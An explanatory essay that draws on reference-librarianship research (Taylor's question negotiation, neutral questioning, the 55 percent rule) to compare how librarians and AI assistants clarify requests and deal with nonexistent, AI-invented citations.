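# What Reference Librarianship Teaches AI Assistants About Clarifying Requests and Nonexistent Sources

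## What do reference librarians do, and why compare AI assistants with them?

Reference librarians help people find information. One of them, Eddie Kristan, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that library patrons had been asking him for books that don't exist since late 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. When a patron asks for one of these books, he searches the library's catalog, then WorldCat, which combines the catalogs of libraries around the world, and finds nothing. Sometimes the patron mentions that the title came from a chatbot, and Kristan has to explain that the chatbot probably made it up.

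The requests became more frequent in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a reading list that a freelancer had generated with AI and hadn't checked. The list named real authors, but several of the books didn't exist. One of them, credited to the novelist Isabel Allende, was *Tidewater Dreams*, the example in InsideHook's *AI References to Fake Books Are Frustrating Librarians*.

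When a patron's source is a chatbot, the chatbot and the librarian handle the same request quite differently. The chatbot produces a title. Kristan searches for it, doesn't find it, and tells the patron so. Librarians have studied how to do this well for more than half a century, along with how to find out what a person wants and when to refer them to someone else. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now get the same kinds of request, so it's worth asking how much of what librarians have learned applies to them.

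### Who does reference work, and what people ask

The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association (ALA), defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need" (*Definitions of Reference*, 2021). Somebody must have the need now, so classes and workshops that staff plan in advance don't count. A librarian who offers to help someone looking lost among the shelves is doing reference work, even if the person hasn't asked a question.

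Reference staff work at a desk, walk the floor (called roving), take appointments, and answer questions by phone, text, video, email and chat. Not all of them are librarians by training. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, approved in September 2025, notes that the staff may include paraprofessionals and students. It also lists chatbots and AI tools among the ways a library might offer reference service, along with the desk and round-the-clock chat.

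Reference librarians and AI assistants look most alike in chat, where both appear as text in a window. AskAway is a chat service shared by post-secondary libraries in British Columbia. Its guidance on AI questions, drafted in June, includes a ready-made message that real library staff are answering ("no bots here!"), for patrons who assume they have reached a machine (AskAway, 2026).

Librarians sort questions into a few kinds. A *directional* question needs no sources beyond those that describe the library itself, such as a floor plan or a schedule. Wisconsin DPI's *Reference Transaction Diagram*, a guide from the state's education department, lists "Where is the youth librarian?" and a request for help with the photocopier as directional. Asking how to get a book from another library counts as reference. A *ready reference* question has a short factual answer that can be checked. The University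 of Phoenix Library's *Ask Us Guidelines*, written for an email service, give a date and the spelling of a name as examples.

A *known-item* request is for one particular book, article or document. These requests can be harder than they sound because people misremember details. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), Rebecca Schneider, then a reference librarian in Richmond, recalls a patron who wanted "Chicago in Black and White." She realized that the patron meant Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. The patron had the wrong title for a real book, so a librarian's failure to find a title does not mean the book is imaginary.

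In *subject research*, the patron has a topic but no particular item in mind. The librarian helps the patron work out a search strategy, choose databases, and judge and cite the sources they find.

In its advice on keeping statistics, RUSA's *Reference Services* admits that librarians still dispute when a known-item request counts as reference, for example when the patron simply can't find the book on the shelf. For a comparison with AI, the more useful distinction is whether the right answer depends on the person's purpose. A date or a title is right or wrong whoever asks, but a good set of sources on a topic depends on what the person wants it for, so the librarian has to find that out.

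### The reference interview

The *reference interview* is the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a patron needs, before and while searching. It can happen face to face, by phone or in writing. *Reference Interview*, from the University of Utah's Marriott Library, gives staff several standard definitions, one of which includes a warning that the need may turn out to differ from the patron's first question.

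Textbooks differ slightly in where they divide the interview. *Reference Librarianship*, a chapter in an open textbook, divides it into five parts: the first question, clarifying it, translating it into possible sources, the search, and follow-up. The profession's standard of conduct, RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023), divides it in much the same way. The first version dates from 1996, and the current one has six headings. Under the first, inclusion, which applies throughout, staff should make the service open to everybody, use the patron's preferred way of communicating where they can, and make no assumptions about the person asking. The other five (approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure) follow the order of the conversation.

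A reference librarian's work begins before anyone asks a question. Staff should be easy to identify, notice who is waiting, put other work aside and greet them. RUSA reasons that first impressions help people decide whether it is safe to share what they have in mind.

The librarian then finds out what the patron needs, a step the guidelines call engagement. RUSA explains that this step exists because people may ask for what they think a library worker can answer, what they are comfortable telling a stranger, or what they can put into words at that moment. So the librarian lets the patron finish, then asks open questions, which the patron answers in their own words, and closed questions, which offer fixed choices. RUSA's 2022 draft of the guidelines gives "Please tell me more about your topic" as an example of an open question and "Do you need a book or an article?" as an example of a closed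 one. The librarian also restates the request, asks whether the restatement is correct, and avoids judging the subject, especially a sensitive one.

Once the search begins, staff should still ask questions, such as what the patron has already tried. They should also explain why they chose a source or a search term, and let the patron watch the search or carry it out with guidance. Patrons can't see the search in chat, so Ask a Librarian, another chat service, has its staff send a short update every two or three minutes. In one of its sample messages, the librarian, still searching, tells the patron that the first place they looked had nothing and names the next one.

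The librarian checks whether the results meet the patron's need and changes the search if they don't. Under the guidelines, the librarian also helps the patron judge whether a source is trustworthy, which includes whether it is accurate, current and unbiased, and who is responsible for it. The guidelines also call for the librarian to consider whether the source's language and reading level suit the person who will use it.

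At the end, the librarian asks whether the patron has what they needed, invites them to come back, and if necessary makes a *referral*, which means sending the person or the question to someone else. When the library can't answer a question, staff should explain that and help identify a place that can. A Penn State manual reproduced in the Association of Research Libraries' *Public Services in Special Collections* adds that librarians who keep helping after the patron has left the desk should give the patron their name and full contact details.

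The guidelines have two limits. First, the committee that wrote the first version looked for observable behaviors associated with patrons' satisfaction rather than with correct answers, and a patron can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Second, none of the behaviors listed under the six headings covers requests for things that don't exist. AskAway wrote its own advice for that situation.

### How an AI assistant answers

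An AI assistant is built around a *large language model*, a program trained on an enormous amount of text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct pieces slightly more likely. Developers then train it further to hold a useful conversation. When somebody asks a question, the model continues the text from there, adding one likely piece at a time until the answer is complete.

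The program doesn't open any documents while doing this. It keeps patterns from its training text, spread across those internal numbers. These patterns let it get a great deal right, and it is more reliable about a famous novel that thousands of texts mention than about an obscure article that hardly any mention.

Citations are easy to imitate because their form is so regular. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References* describes a patron who wanted the full text of "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework," supposedly on pages 133 to 147 of the *Journal of African American Studies* for June 2009. The journal is real, the volume and issue numbers are valid, and the named author is a real scholar, but the article does not exist. San Diego State University Library's *What is an AI hallucination?* tells students that a tool that produces such a reference isn't malfunctioning.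 The same process produces true and false references, and they look the same on the page.

Schneider made a related point about the ChatGPT of 2023. The only "source" of its text, she wrote for the Library of Virginia, was the entire dataset behind it, so it had nothing in particular to cite. That was a fair description of a chatbot without search. Many assistants can now search, and then the procedure is different. The model writes a query, ordinary search software runs the query on the web or in a database, and the text of the results goes into the model's input together with the question. The model still writes its answer by predicting one piece after another, but it now has the pages to work from. (The definition of generative AI in AskAway's 2026 draft has such tools operating "within the boundaries of their training," which doesn't fit an assistant that has just read this morning's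 web page.)

Search gives the assistant a source outside the model that can be checked. The user can compare the page with the answer, and the assistant can reread it. Without search, if the user asks where a claim came from, the model can only generate more text by the same method, and that text may be another correctly formatted reference to a source that doesn't exist.

An AI assistant can draw on a real source and still give a wrong answer. Carnegie Mellon University's library launched its own assistant, ScottAI, in July 2025. The following February, a user asked whether the library offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI wrongly answered yes, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. *Beyond the Chatbot* (CMU Libraries, 2026) explains that ScottAI had found a library news item from 2019 and treated it as current. Under RUSA's counting rules, this wasn't a reference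 question, because it was about the library's own services. The error is much easier to deal with than an invented article, though, because the page was real and dated, and anyone who opened it could see the problem. Haoyong Lan, the librarian who leads the project, has since connected ScottAI to the library's live catalog and several other databases.

### Three tasks in common

Librarians and AI assistants both have to find out what the person needs, admit when an item can't be found, and hand off cases that someone else should handle.

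Librarians gave ScottAI instructions for the first of these, including when to ask a follow-up question instead of assuming it has understood. In one conversation, a user wanted research by Charles M. Eastman on building information modeling, but the first search returned material about Charles M. Blow, a columnist. ScottAI asked the user to clarify and eventually pointed to CumInCAD, a specialized index of research on computer-aided architectural design, which the user didn't need to have heard of. Lan calls this the real reference conversation. The example is modest, though, because the user had given a full name and a topic, and the search had gone wrong. Finding out what someone needs is harder when the request is clear but the person needs something else.

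Admitting that an item can't be found is awkward even for a librarian, because an empty search doesn't prove that the item doesn't exist. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University's library, says she tells the patron "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it." She can say this because she has looked, and she claims no more than she knows. An AI assistant that answers from training alone hasn't searched anywhere, so it can't truthfully say the same. An assistant with search can do so if it runs the search and reports that it found nothing.

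AskAway has its staff refer questions that fall outside the service's scope, require specialist knowledge, or would take unreasonably long to answer. RUSA gives tax help and medical subjects as examples of needs that may lie beyond a librarian's role. In a demonstration by Lan, ScottAI also makes a referral, connecting a user who asks about managing research data with the library's specialists instead of attempting the consultation itself. It can do that because the specialists work for the same library. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such specialists available, so it has to send the user to people who haven't been told to expect them.

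## Why do people often ask for something other than what they need?

RUSA's guidelines tell librarians to expect a gap between what a patron first asks for and what the patron needs. The classic account of that gap is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor interviewed *special librarians*, who work for companies, government agencies and similar organizations, and they described requests that changed completely once they began talking to the person. A request for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* turned into a company proposal on commercial aviation. Someone who asked for an address from a directory turned out to need a search on molds. Another person only wanted to check that a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up looking for information on rat repellents.

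All of these requests were clear. A librarian could have answered any of them exactly and still not have helped.

### Taylor's four levels of need

Taylor described four levels that a need goes through before it reaches the library:

1. The *visceral need* is the actual need before the person has expressed it. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction, and the person probably can't put it into words.
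2. The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head of something they are unsure about. Spoken aloud, it would be ambiguous and would ramble. People at this stage sometimes talk to a colleague, hoping that the conversation will clear things up.
3. The *formalized need* is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The person may not have thought yet about what the library can supply.
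4. The *compromised need* is the question as the person presents it to the library, after recasting it to fit what they expect to find there, such as a book, a report or a table.

The levels shade into one another, and Taylor meant them only as convenient points along a continuum.

People arrive with a compromised need partly because they see the librarian as part of the system. One librarian told Taylor, "For most people, I am the information system." Unless they know the librarian well, they start by asking for something definite, often a particular publication. Taylor also suspected that people ask very specific questions because they are embarrassed to show what they don't know. So a precise request is weak evidence that the person has a precise need.

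The librarian works backwards with the patron from the compromised need to the formalized one and, if possible, to the conscious one. The librarian then turns what they have learned into terms that the catalogs and indexes use, which produces one or more new compromised questions. In Taylor's scheme, somebody always has to compromise the question before a search can start. The patron's version causes trouble because the patron made it alone, usually without knowing how the library's files worked.

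### One request from start to finish

Taylor reports only how the *Aviation Week* case began and ended, so the details in between are imagined here. Suppose the patron is an engineer at a firm that makes parts for military aircraft. At first she has only a nagging sense that the firm depends too much on one customer. Over lunch she tries to explain this to a colleague. She says airlines are buying jets and some of the firm's parts might suit them, but she doesn't know who makes those decisions or what rules apply. Eventually she can state clearly what she wants to know, which is what parts airlines will need over the next five years and which of those the firm could make. Then she remembers that the library subscribes to *Aviation Week*, which covers airlines, so she asks for the latest issue.

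The librarian now needs five kinds of information. Taylor called them filters, because the question passes through them and the librarian picks out what will help the search. They come in roughly the following order, though one remark from the patron may supply several at once.

- **Subject.** The librarian asks whether she is interested in military or civil aviation, and in whole aircraft or parts. Taylor's librarians sometimes stopped here to run a quick search, then came back and asked whether the results were in the right area.
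- **Objective and motivation.** She is writing a proposal for the firm's management. This changes the job, since one issue of a magazine won't support a proposal. Taylor thought this was probably the most critical filter, and he noticed that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it.
- **Personal background.** She understands the parts but has never studied a market. She needs an introduction to how airlines buy things, and she can do without one to engineering.
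- **Fit with the files.** No index has a heading for markets that a parts maker might enter. The librarian translates the question into headings that do exist, such as airline orders, traffic forecasts and safety regulations. Taylor counted the librarian's memory of "who knows what" among the files, so the librarian might also suggest a colleague who used to work for an airline.
- **Acceptable answers.** If the proposal is due on Friday, she wants a few recent summaries with figures in them. With three months to spare, she might want a full search.

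She may still want the magazine, as one source among several.

### What Taylor's account rests on

Taylor taped open-ended interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Christina Pikas points out in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* (2007) that he didn't explain how he chose the librarians or analyzed what they told him, and that he supported his conclusions with only a few quotations. In his fuller report, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), Taylor thanks ten people, apparently the librarians he interviewed, at eight organizations, including TRW Systems, RAND, Bell Laboratories, the Picatinny Arsenal and the Federal Aviation Agency.

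Taylor chose special librarians because they got substantial questions from motivated, critical people and couldn't find the material without understanding the question. They were good subjects for a study of how librarians negotiate a request, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often public library patrons ask for something other than what they need. Taylor acknowledged that no quantitative data existed.

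The four levels have even less support, because they didn't come from the interviews. Taylor credits them in a note to a 1961 paper by James W. Perry and to an article of his own from 1962. David Tyckoson (2015), in an essay on *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, mistakenly says that Taylor created the levels from his interviews and from students' search logs. Tyckoson also reports Yu-Wei Chang's analysis of what other researchers cite the paper for, in which the four levels came first, with 32 percent. Unlike the five filters, then, the most cited part of the paper is a plausible description that Taylor brought to the study rather than a finding from it.

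The student logs offer a little independent support. About twenty Lehigh undergraduates recorded their searches on topics they had chosen. One wanted to know how the amplifier in a particular Philco memory unit worked, ran out of specific information, and decided to find out how to analyze that type of amplifier in general. He changed his question to fit what he could find, even though no librarian was negotiating with him. But Taylor had told the students beforehand that their questions might change, so it isn't surprising that they reported changes.

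### Needs that nobody can specify

Taylor's scheme includes a stage at which the person can state the question rationally, and a good librarian can recover that statement. Nicholas Belkin doubted that such a statement usually exists. *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) argues that people look for information because they recognize an *anomalous state of knowledge*: something is missing or wrong in what they know about a topic, and they generally can't specify what would correct it. A gardener whose tomatoes are dying can describe the leaves, but she can't ask for material on the fungus responsible because she needs help finding out that it is a fungus.

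Belkin and his colleagues were criticizing the search software of the time, which returned the documents that most closely resembled the request. This only works well if people can specify what they need, and if a request resembles the document that would answer it. They thought both assumptions were unrealistic. An author writes a document to explain what they know, whereas a request describes what somebody doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike. They presented their view as a restatement, and perhaps an extension, of Taylor's.

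They interviewed 35 people about the problems behind their searches and mapped the connections between words in each account. They judged that ordinary matching would have suited only two of the 35. This was an intuitive judgment in a feasibility study for a different kind of system, so the figure isn't a measured failure rate. Their practical advice has held up better than their software. If people can't specify the information they lack, asking about the problem they are trying to solve is more useful, which is close to what Taylor's librarians said about asking why.

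Even this account applies only to people who have noticed a gap in their knowledge. *The Initial Exploration Problem in Knowledge Graph Exploration* (2026) concerns people who have no idea where to start with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. They don't yet know what they are missing or how to find out. A librarian who asks such a person to describe the problem may not get much of an answer either.

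### Questions that belong to somebody else

Sometimes the patron can't explain the need because it isn't theirs. Melissa Gross, a library researcher, calls a question that someone else gave the asker an *imposed query*. It usually comes from a teacher, parent, colleague, supervisor, relative or friend. In one study, 25 percent of adult public library patrons said they were looking for information for another person. The share is probably higher in school and university libraries, where teachers set much of the work.

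Gross argues that the usual interview techniques don't carry over to imposed queries. If the librarian asks what the information is for, the patron may only be able to guess. The patron also can't say with authority whether the results are right, so the librarian loses the feedback that would normally correct a misunderstanding and can aim only for an answer that is probably right. Gross therefore wants the librarian to find out first whose question it is.

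Taylor's librarians had met the same difficulty. One described a vice president who sent a capable researcher to the library as a "high level messenger". The researcher might not know the reason for the request, so the librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without making the researcher look bad.

### Misheard and misremembered requests

People can also get the words wrong when they pass on someone else's request. In *Oranges and peaches*, Patricia Dewdney and Gillian Michell (1996) retell a story from an email list for reference librarians. An undergraduate asked for a book called *Oranges and Peaches*, which wasn't in the catalog. He searched his backpack for the author's name and found "Charles somebody," then shouted that his professor had called the book the "Bible of evolution." The librarian realized he wanted Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Other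 versions of the story were going around, so it may have been embellished.

Dewdney and Michell call such cases *communication accidents*, and they had collected several hundred records of reference interviews that went wrong. They sorted the accidents into four kinds:

- In a *no-harm-done* accident, the librarian notices at once that they haven't heard properly, and asks again.
- In an *unrecognized librarian-originated* accident, the librarian hears something else and doesn't notice. One librarian thought that a patron wanted to know how to ride a whale. The patron wanted to know how to write a will.
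- In a *secondhand* accident, the patron accurately repeats an earlier misunderstanding, as the student did with Darwin.
- In a *creative reconstruction*, the patron remembers the meaning but not the words, and asks for "Animal Graveyard" instead of the novel *Pet Sematary*.

The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, because cases of each kind of problem were deliberately not counted and most of the examples depend on librarians' memories.

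The student who wanted Darwin had the title wrong, but he wanted exactly the book his professor had assigned and had no unspoken purpose that would have changed the search. The librarian worked out the title from details the student let slip in anger. Dewdney and Michell think a librarian can draw out such details by asking about the situation. For example, when a patron says "I was told to ask for Eric," it helps to ask who said so. If it was an education professor talking about articles, the patron needs ERIC, an index of education research.

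Dewdney and Michell also explain why first requests contain so few clues. Someone with whiteflies on their aspidistra will usually just ask where the books on house plants are, and a librarian who mishears may send them to the books on house plans. Drawing on the linguist Thomas Eichman, Dewdney and Michell suggest that the first question is mostly a way of making contact. The patron wants to know whether this is the right place and whether the librarian is free to help before describing the problem in detail.

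### The case for taking people at their word

Patrick Wilson, a former reference librarian who twice headed the library school at Berkeley, thought that librarians should usually take requests at face value. Cheryl Morgenstern (2009), in *Journal Article Review*, summarizes his 1986 argument. His Face Value Rule holds that "information requested is information wanted", so the librarian should ask questions only to clarify the wording. He contrasted it with a Purpose Rule, under which a librarian treats a request for a source as a means to some further end. Even then, he thought the librarian should ask about that end only with special reason to think that the patron didn't know the sources. Patrons may have good reasons for keeping their purposes private, and a librarian who insists on knowing may drive them away.

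Wilson argued this from principle. Howard White (2019) explains in *Patrick Wilson* that Wilson worked by reflection and thought experiments, though he drew on other people's studies. White also describes Wilson's distinction between consultants and aids, which helps explain the rule. A *consultant* knows a subject's literature from the inside and can recommend what to read for a given purpose. An *aid* can only follow instructions to look things up in catalogs and indexes. Wilson thought most librarians were closer to aids. If he was right, a patron who explains their purpose to a librarian gives up some privacy and may not get much better advice in return.

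Catherine Sheldrick Ross took the other side in 2003. According to Morgenstern's summary, Ross granted that some patrons ask for just what they need, but cited a figure from Dewdney and Michell that about 40 percent don't. She therefore wanted librarians to interview patrons in almost every case, and argued that this saves time by preventing searches for the wrong thing. The figure is in line with earlier studies that Dewdney and Michell mention, in which about half of first requests needed an interview.

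If 40 percent is right, taking requests at face value works more often than not. But the librarian can't tell which requests are the exceptions. *Oranges and Peaches* sounds like a book, and a request for *Aviation Week* sounds like a request for a magazine. Dewdney and Michell criticize libraries that put less trained staff at the desk and expect them to refer the difficult questions to others, because this assumes difficult questions are easy to recognize.

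Ross's figure doesn't address Wilson's point about privacy, though, because it doesn't measure how many patrons would mind being asked. A librarian can repeat the request back without asking for anything personal, which lets the patron say "Not house *plans*, house *plants*!", but this only catches mishearing. The engineer would still have confirmed that she wanted *Aviation Week*, and the student that he wanted *Oranges and Peaches*. To discover a compromised need, the librarian has to learn something about the patron's situation, and so needs a way to ask about it without prying.

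### What a typed prompt has in common with a compromised need

People asking an AI assistant a question don't need to know subject headings and can write as much as they like. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), which applies Taylor's levels to language models, counts this as an advantage, since people can begin before they have a finished question and refine it in conversation. This is convincing for the conscious need, because a rambling description works as a prompt. The same chapter extends the claim to the visceral need, which is harder to accept because people can't type a need that Taylor described as probably inexpressible.

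Even a long prompt has the main weakness of a compromised need, which is that it contains only what the user thought to include. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) puts this formally. Let $E$ be the information that the user states, and $I$ the information that a complete answer also depends on but the user leaves out, such as assumptions, the conventions of a field and detailed requirements. If $f$ is the language model, the ideal answer is

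$$y^* = f(E, I)$$

but a model that simply responds to the prompt produces

$$\hat{y} = f(E).$$

The model is the same in both lines, so the difference comes entirely from the missing information. The assistant can reduce the difference by estimating $I$, either by asking the user or by inferring it from what the user has said. In the *Aviation Week* case, $E$ is the name of a magazine, and $I$ includes the proposal. An assistant that found the latest issue would have dealt with $E$ perfectly but might not have helped with the proposal.

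Users may not know what they have left out. *The Pneuma Project* (2026), a paper on finding data for an analysis, distinguishes the *latent* need, which is what the task requires, from the *active* need, which is the user's current guess at it. The guess changes as the user explores, as the Lehigh student's question did when he ran out of information about his amplifier.

A prompt can also carry an imposed query, and a machine may now be relaying it. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which builds on both Taylor and Belkin, allows for an automated agent acting on a need for analysis. Like the vice president's researcher, an agent sent by a person or another program to look something up may have the request without the reason for it, in which case it can't give the reason when another system asks.

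Evidence from before chatbots suggests that a poor opening request matters less than what happens next. Ragnar Nordlie's *User revealment* compared logs of people searching online alone with conversations between patrons and librarians. Both groups began with requests that were too general for what they wanted, but their searches then developed very differently, and those with a librarian succeeded far more often. The people who asked a librarian may have differed from those who searched alone, so the conversation may not fully explain their greater success.

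One of the librarians Taylor interviewed had no faith in written questions, because "you get no feedback with writing." A chat assistant can give feedback. Taylor considered a similar use for ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, suggesting that it might ask people "What do you intend to do with this information?" He didn't expect the program to do much with the reply, but he thought the question could still help by making people define and limit what they were asking. A current language model can also use the reply.

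## Which questions bring out the need, and do they improve the answer?

Closed questions, as RUSA uses the term, offer the patron fixed choices, and open questions don't. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a study of library chat, includes examples that librarians typed, such as the closed question "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" and the open question "How are you hoping to use this information?"

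The question about use is also a *neutral question*, a kind that Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney recommended to librarians in 1986. Neutral questions come from Dervin's theory of *sense-making*, in which a person in some situation runs into a gap in their understanding and looks for information they can use to get past it. Lin (2010) explains in *Neutral Questioning* that the librarian asks about the situation, the gap and the use. The patron can answer freely, but the librarian still steers the conversation.

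A neutral question is open and asks about something the patron knows better than the librarian does. "What kind of book would you like?" is open but not neutral, because it leaves the patron to work out which of the library's books would help. On Robert Taylor's account, this is the step where a need becomes a compromised need.

### One request handled three ways

The following conversations are invented. A man walks up to the desk of a public library and asks, "Do you have anything on bees?"

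Suppose the librarian asks only closed questions. She asks whether the book is for an adult or a child, and the patron says it's for an adult. She asks whether he wants to read about keeping bees or about their biology, and after a moment he says, "Keeping them, I suppose." She takes him to the beekeeping manuals, and he goes home with a book on starting a hive, which he doesn't want to do.

An open question brings out more of the need. "What would you like to know about bees?" the librarian asks, and the patron says, "How close to a house you're allowed to keep them." Now she knows to look for rules instead of manuals, but she still doesn't know which town's rules he needs or whether he is the one with the bees.

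With neutral questions, she might start with the situation: "What's going on that made you think of bees?" He says his neighbor is about to put two hives along their shared fence, and his own daughter is allergic to stings. She asks about the gap: "What are you stuck on?" He doesn't know whether the town has a rule about hives or who would enforce it. Then she asks about the use: "What would you like to be able to do once you know?" He wants to talk to the neighbor on Saturday, and he'd rather bring a copy of the rule than start an argument. She looks up the town's ordinance and prints the page.

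An invented example can always be made to favor neutral questions. If the man had wanted to start keeping bees, two closed questions would have been the fastest way to the right shelf. Closed questions also work well once the librarian has a definite idea to check. In one chat that Radford and Connaway quote, a librarian asked whether the patron meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal. The patron meant John Stevens III, a railroad pioneer, and one exchange settled it. Closed questions cause trouble when a librarian asks them too early, because the choices then come from the librarian's own guess about the need. In 1972, Geraldine King described it as a common problem that librarians skipped the open questions and went straight to closed ones and the search.

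A question's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. "Can you tell me more about what you are looking for?" sounds like an invitation to talk, but a patron can answer it with "yes." One chat librarian asked, "Can I ask what grade level this is for," and explained that this would help in choosing something neither too technical nor too easy. The patron typed only "Ok."

### Why a bare "why" can offend

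The most direct way to learn someone's purpose is to ask "Why do you want this information?", but trainers often tell librarians not to. In *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, Dewdney and Michell (1997) draw on linguistics, philosophy and cognitive science to argue that "why" questions are ambiguous, which can lead to useless or even hostile replies. Suppose a woman asks for a book on bankruptcy and the librarian says, "Why do you want it?" The librarian wants help choosing a book, but the woman may think she is being asked to justify herself and say that it's none of the librarian's business. Or she may take the question literally and give an unhelpful answer, such as "Because I need to read about bankruptcy."

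Dewdney and Michell suggest two remedies. One is for the librarian to explain the reason for asking. In the bankruptcy example, the librarian might say, "We have legal guides, histories, and books on getting out of debt, and I'd like to give you the right one. Can you tell me a little about what you need it for?" This lets the woman see that the question is about the search. The other is to ask a neutral question instead, such as "What would you like the book to help you with?"

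Either way, the patron can choose how much to reveal. The woman can say "I just want to know how it works" without mentioning her own debts. This partly answers Patrick Wilson's objection that patrons may have good reasons to keep their purposes private, though a patron who wants to say nothing still has to refuse to answer.

Asking about school assignments takes similar tact. A librarian who knows that a teacher set the question can ask about the teacher's requirements, but "Is this a homework assignment?" can put people off. The researchers who studied the chat transcripts recommend asking, "Can you tell me more about what you're working on?" instead.

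### Paraphrasing and the closing question

Before searching, a librarian can *paraphrase* the request, restating it in different words from the patron's. "OK so it sounds like you want to protest the election results," one chat librarian wrote. A paraphrase shows the patron how the librarian understands the purpose of the request, while repeating the patron's own words only catches mishearing. The librarian with the bee question might say, "So you'd like to know what the town allows before you talk to your neighbor?" The man might then add something she wouldn't have searched for, such as whether moving the hives back from the fence would make any difference.

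After giving the answer, the librarian asks a *follow-up question*. Trainers in Maryland taught librarians to ask, "Does this completely answer your question?" The word "completely" makes it easier for a patron with a partial answer to say so. "Is there anything else?" is a weaker check because it sounds like an invitation to ask a new question, and a patron who is still puzzled about the old one may say no and leave. If the patron says the answer isn't complete, the interview can start again with better information, because the patron can now say what is wrong with the first answer.

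Librarians paraphrase and follow up far less often than their guidelines recommend. Wyoma van Duinkerken and two colleagues reviewed 1,435 chats at Texas A&M University and found that staff restated the question in 10 percent of them and asked a follow-up question in 31 percent.

### The 55 percent rule

To find out whether these techniques improve answers, researchers need a way to score the answers. The usual method since the early 1970s has been *unobtrusive testing*. Researchers write questions with known answers, and send people posing as patrons, called proxies, to ask them at the desk or by phone. The staff don't know that anyone is testing them. In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure summed up the results of such tests as the *55 percent rule*: library staff correctly answer only about 55 percent of the factual and bibliographic questions they receive. (A bibliographic question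 is one about a particular publication, such as whether the library has it.)

Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* reports how staff failed in a Hernon and McClure test of government documents service. In 96 of the 149 failures, the staff member gave wrong information. That was about three times as common as saying they didn't know and not referring the proxy to anybody, which happened in 30. In the other 23, they wrongly claimed that the library didn't own the source.

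Whitlatch, writing in 1989, thought researchers were giving the 55 percent figure too much weight. She had asked librarians at five academic libraries in northern California to survey every fifth reference transaction, with separate questionnaires for the patron and the librarian, and got 257 matching pairs. Only 11 percent of the questions were requests for a specific fact, 18 percent concerned a particular citation, and the other 71 percent were requests for material on a subject or for help using the library's sources. Unobtrusive tests hardly covered that last group. Thomas Childers, who had helped develop the tests, similarly estimated that they covered about an eighth of the range of reference questions.

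The 55 percent figure doesn't measure how well the same librarians handle subject searches. Defenders of the tests could argue that librarians who get easy questions wrong probably do worse on hard ones, and Hernon and McClure did regard factual and bibliographic questions as two of the easier types. But the librarians in Whitlatch's survey rated factual questions as somewhat less routine than the others. They knew the subjects of these questions a little less well and used the sources for them somewhat less often. A librarian who often helps students find articles on a topic may get little practice at looking up a government statistic.

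Whitlatch's other objection, that a proxy has a question but no need behind it, matters more for research on questioning. The proxies in these tests gave few clues, did not suggest places to look, and had no deadline or assignment. They could not truthfully answer a question like "How are you hoping to use this?" Real patrons also tell the librarian how the search is going, and in Whitlatch's data this feedback was associated with better outcomes. Tests with proxies may therefore underestimate how much a librarian can achieve by asking.

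Hernon and McClure answered that these questions obviously didn't represent all reference work, and that researchers using other methods had got similar results. Charles Bunge and Marjorie Murfin's survey of real patrons at 31 libraries supports the second point. It counted a success only when the patron had found just what they wanted and was completely satisfied. By this standard, librarians succeeded with 56 percent of all questions and 47 percent of factual ones. Complete satisfaction isn't the same as a correct answer, so the near match with 55 percent is partly luck. Still, it is hard to blame the low scores entirely on proxies when real patrons reported so many failures.

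### Do librarians who ask get more answers right?

The most widely repeated figures come from Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward's 1985 report on an unobtrusive test of Maryland's public libraries. Librarians who negotiated the question answered correctly 62 percent of the time, while those who didn't were almost never right. Librarians who finished by asking whether they had answered the question were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who didn't ask. Yet librarians negotiated in only 49 percent of encounters and asked the follow-up question in only 12 percent.

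These figures don't all fit together. The ones for the follow-up question give an overall accuracy of

$$0.12 \times 76 + 0.88 \times 52 \approx 55 \text{ percent},$$

which is what the 55 percent rule predicts. But if librarians negotiated 49 percent of the questions, got 62 percent of those right, and got almost none of the others right, their overall accuracy would have been

$$0.49 \times 62 + 0.51 \times 0 \approx 30 \text{ percent}.$$

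The "almost never" may apply only to questions that the proxies first asked so vaguely that nobody could have answered them without asking for more. Otherwise, the finding has been misreported in the retelling, because it can't describe the accuracy of every librarian who looked up an answer without asking anything first.

The follow-up figures are consistent, but they don't show that asking the question caused the better answers. Asking can help, because if the patron says the answer isn't quite right, the librarian can try again. But careful librarians may be more likely both to ask the question and to search well. A librarian who has found a good answer may also be more willing to ask about it than one who has found nothing and wants the patron to leave.

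Later researchers confirmed that librarians often don't ask clarifying questions. In a long series of studies at the University of Western Ontario, library students visited a library of their choice, asked a question and wrote down what happened. The librarians asked clarifying questions in 51 percent of visits from 1991 to 1993. Ross and Nilsen (2000), in *Has the internet changed anything in reference?*, repeated the exercise between 1998 and 2000 and found 48 percent. The students were training to be librarians, so they may have been unusually alert to a missing interview, but their figures are very close to Maryland's 49 percent.

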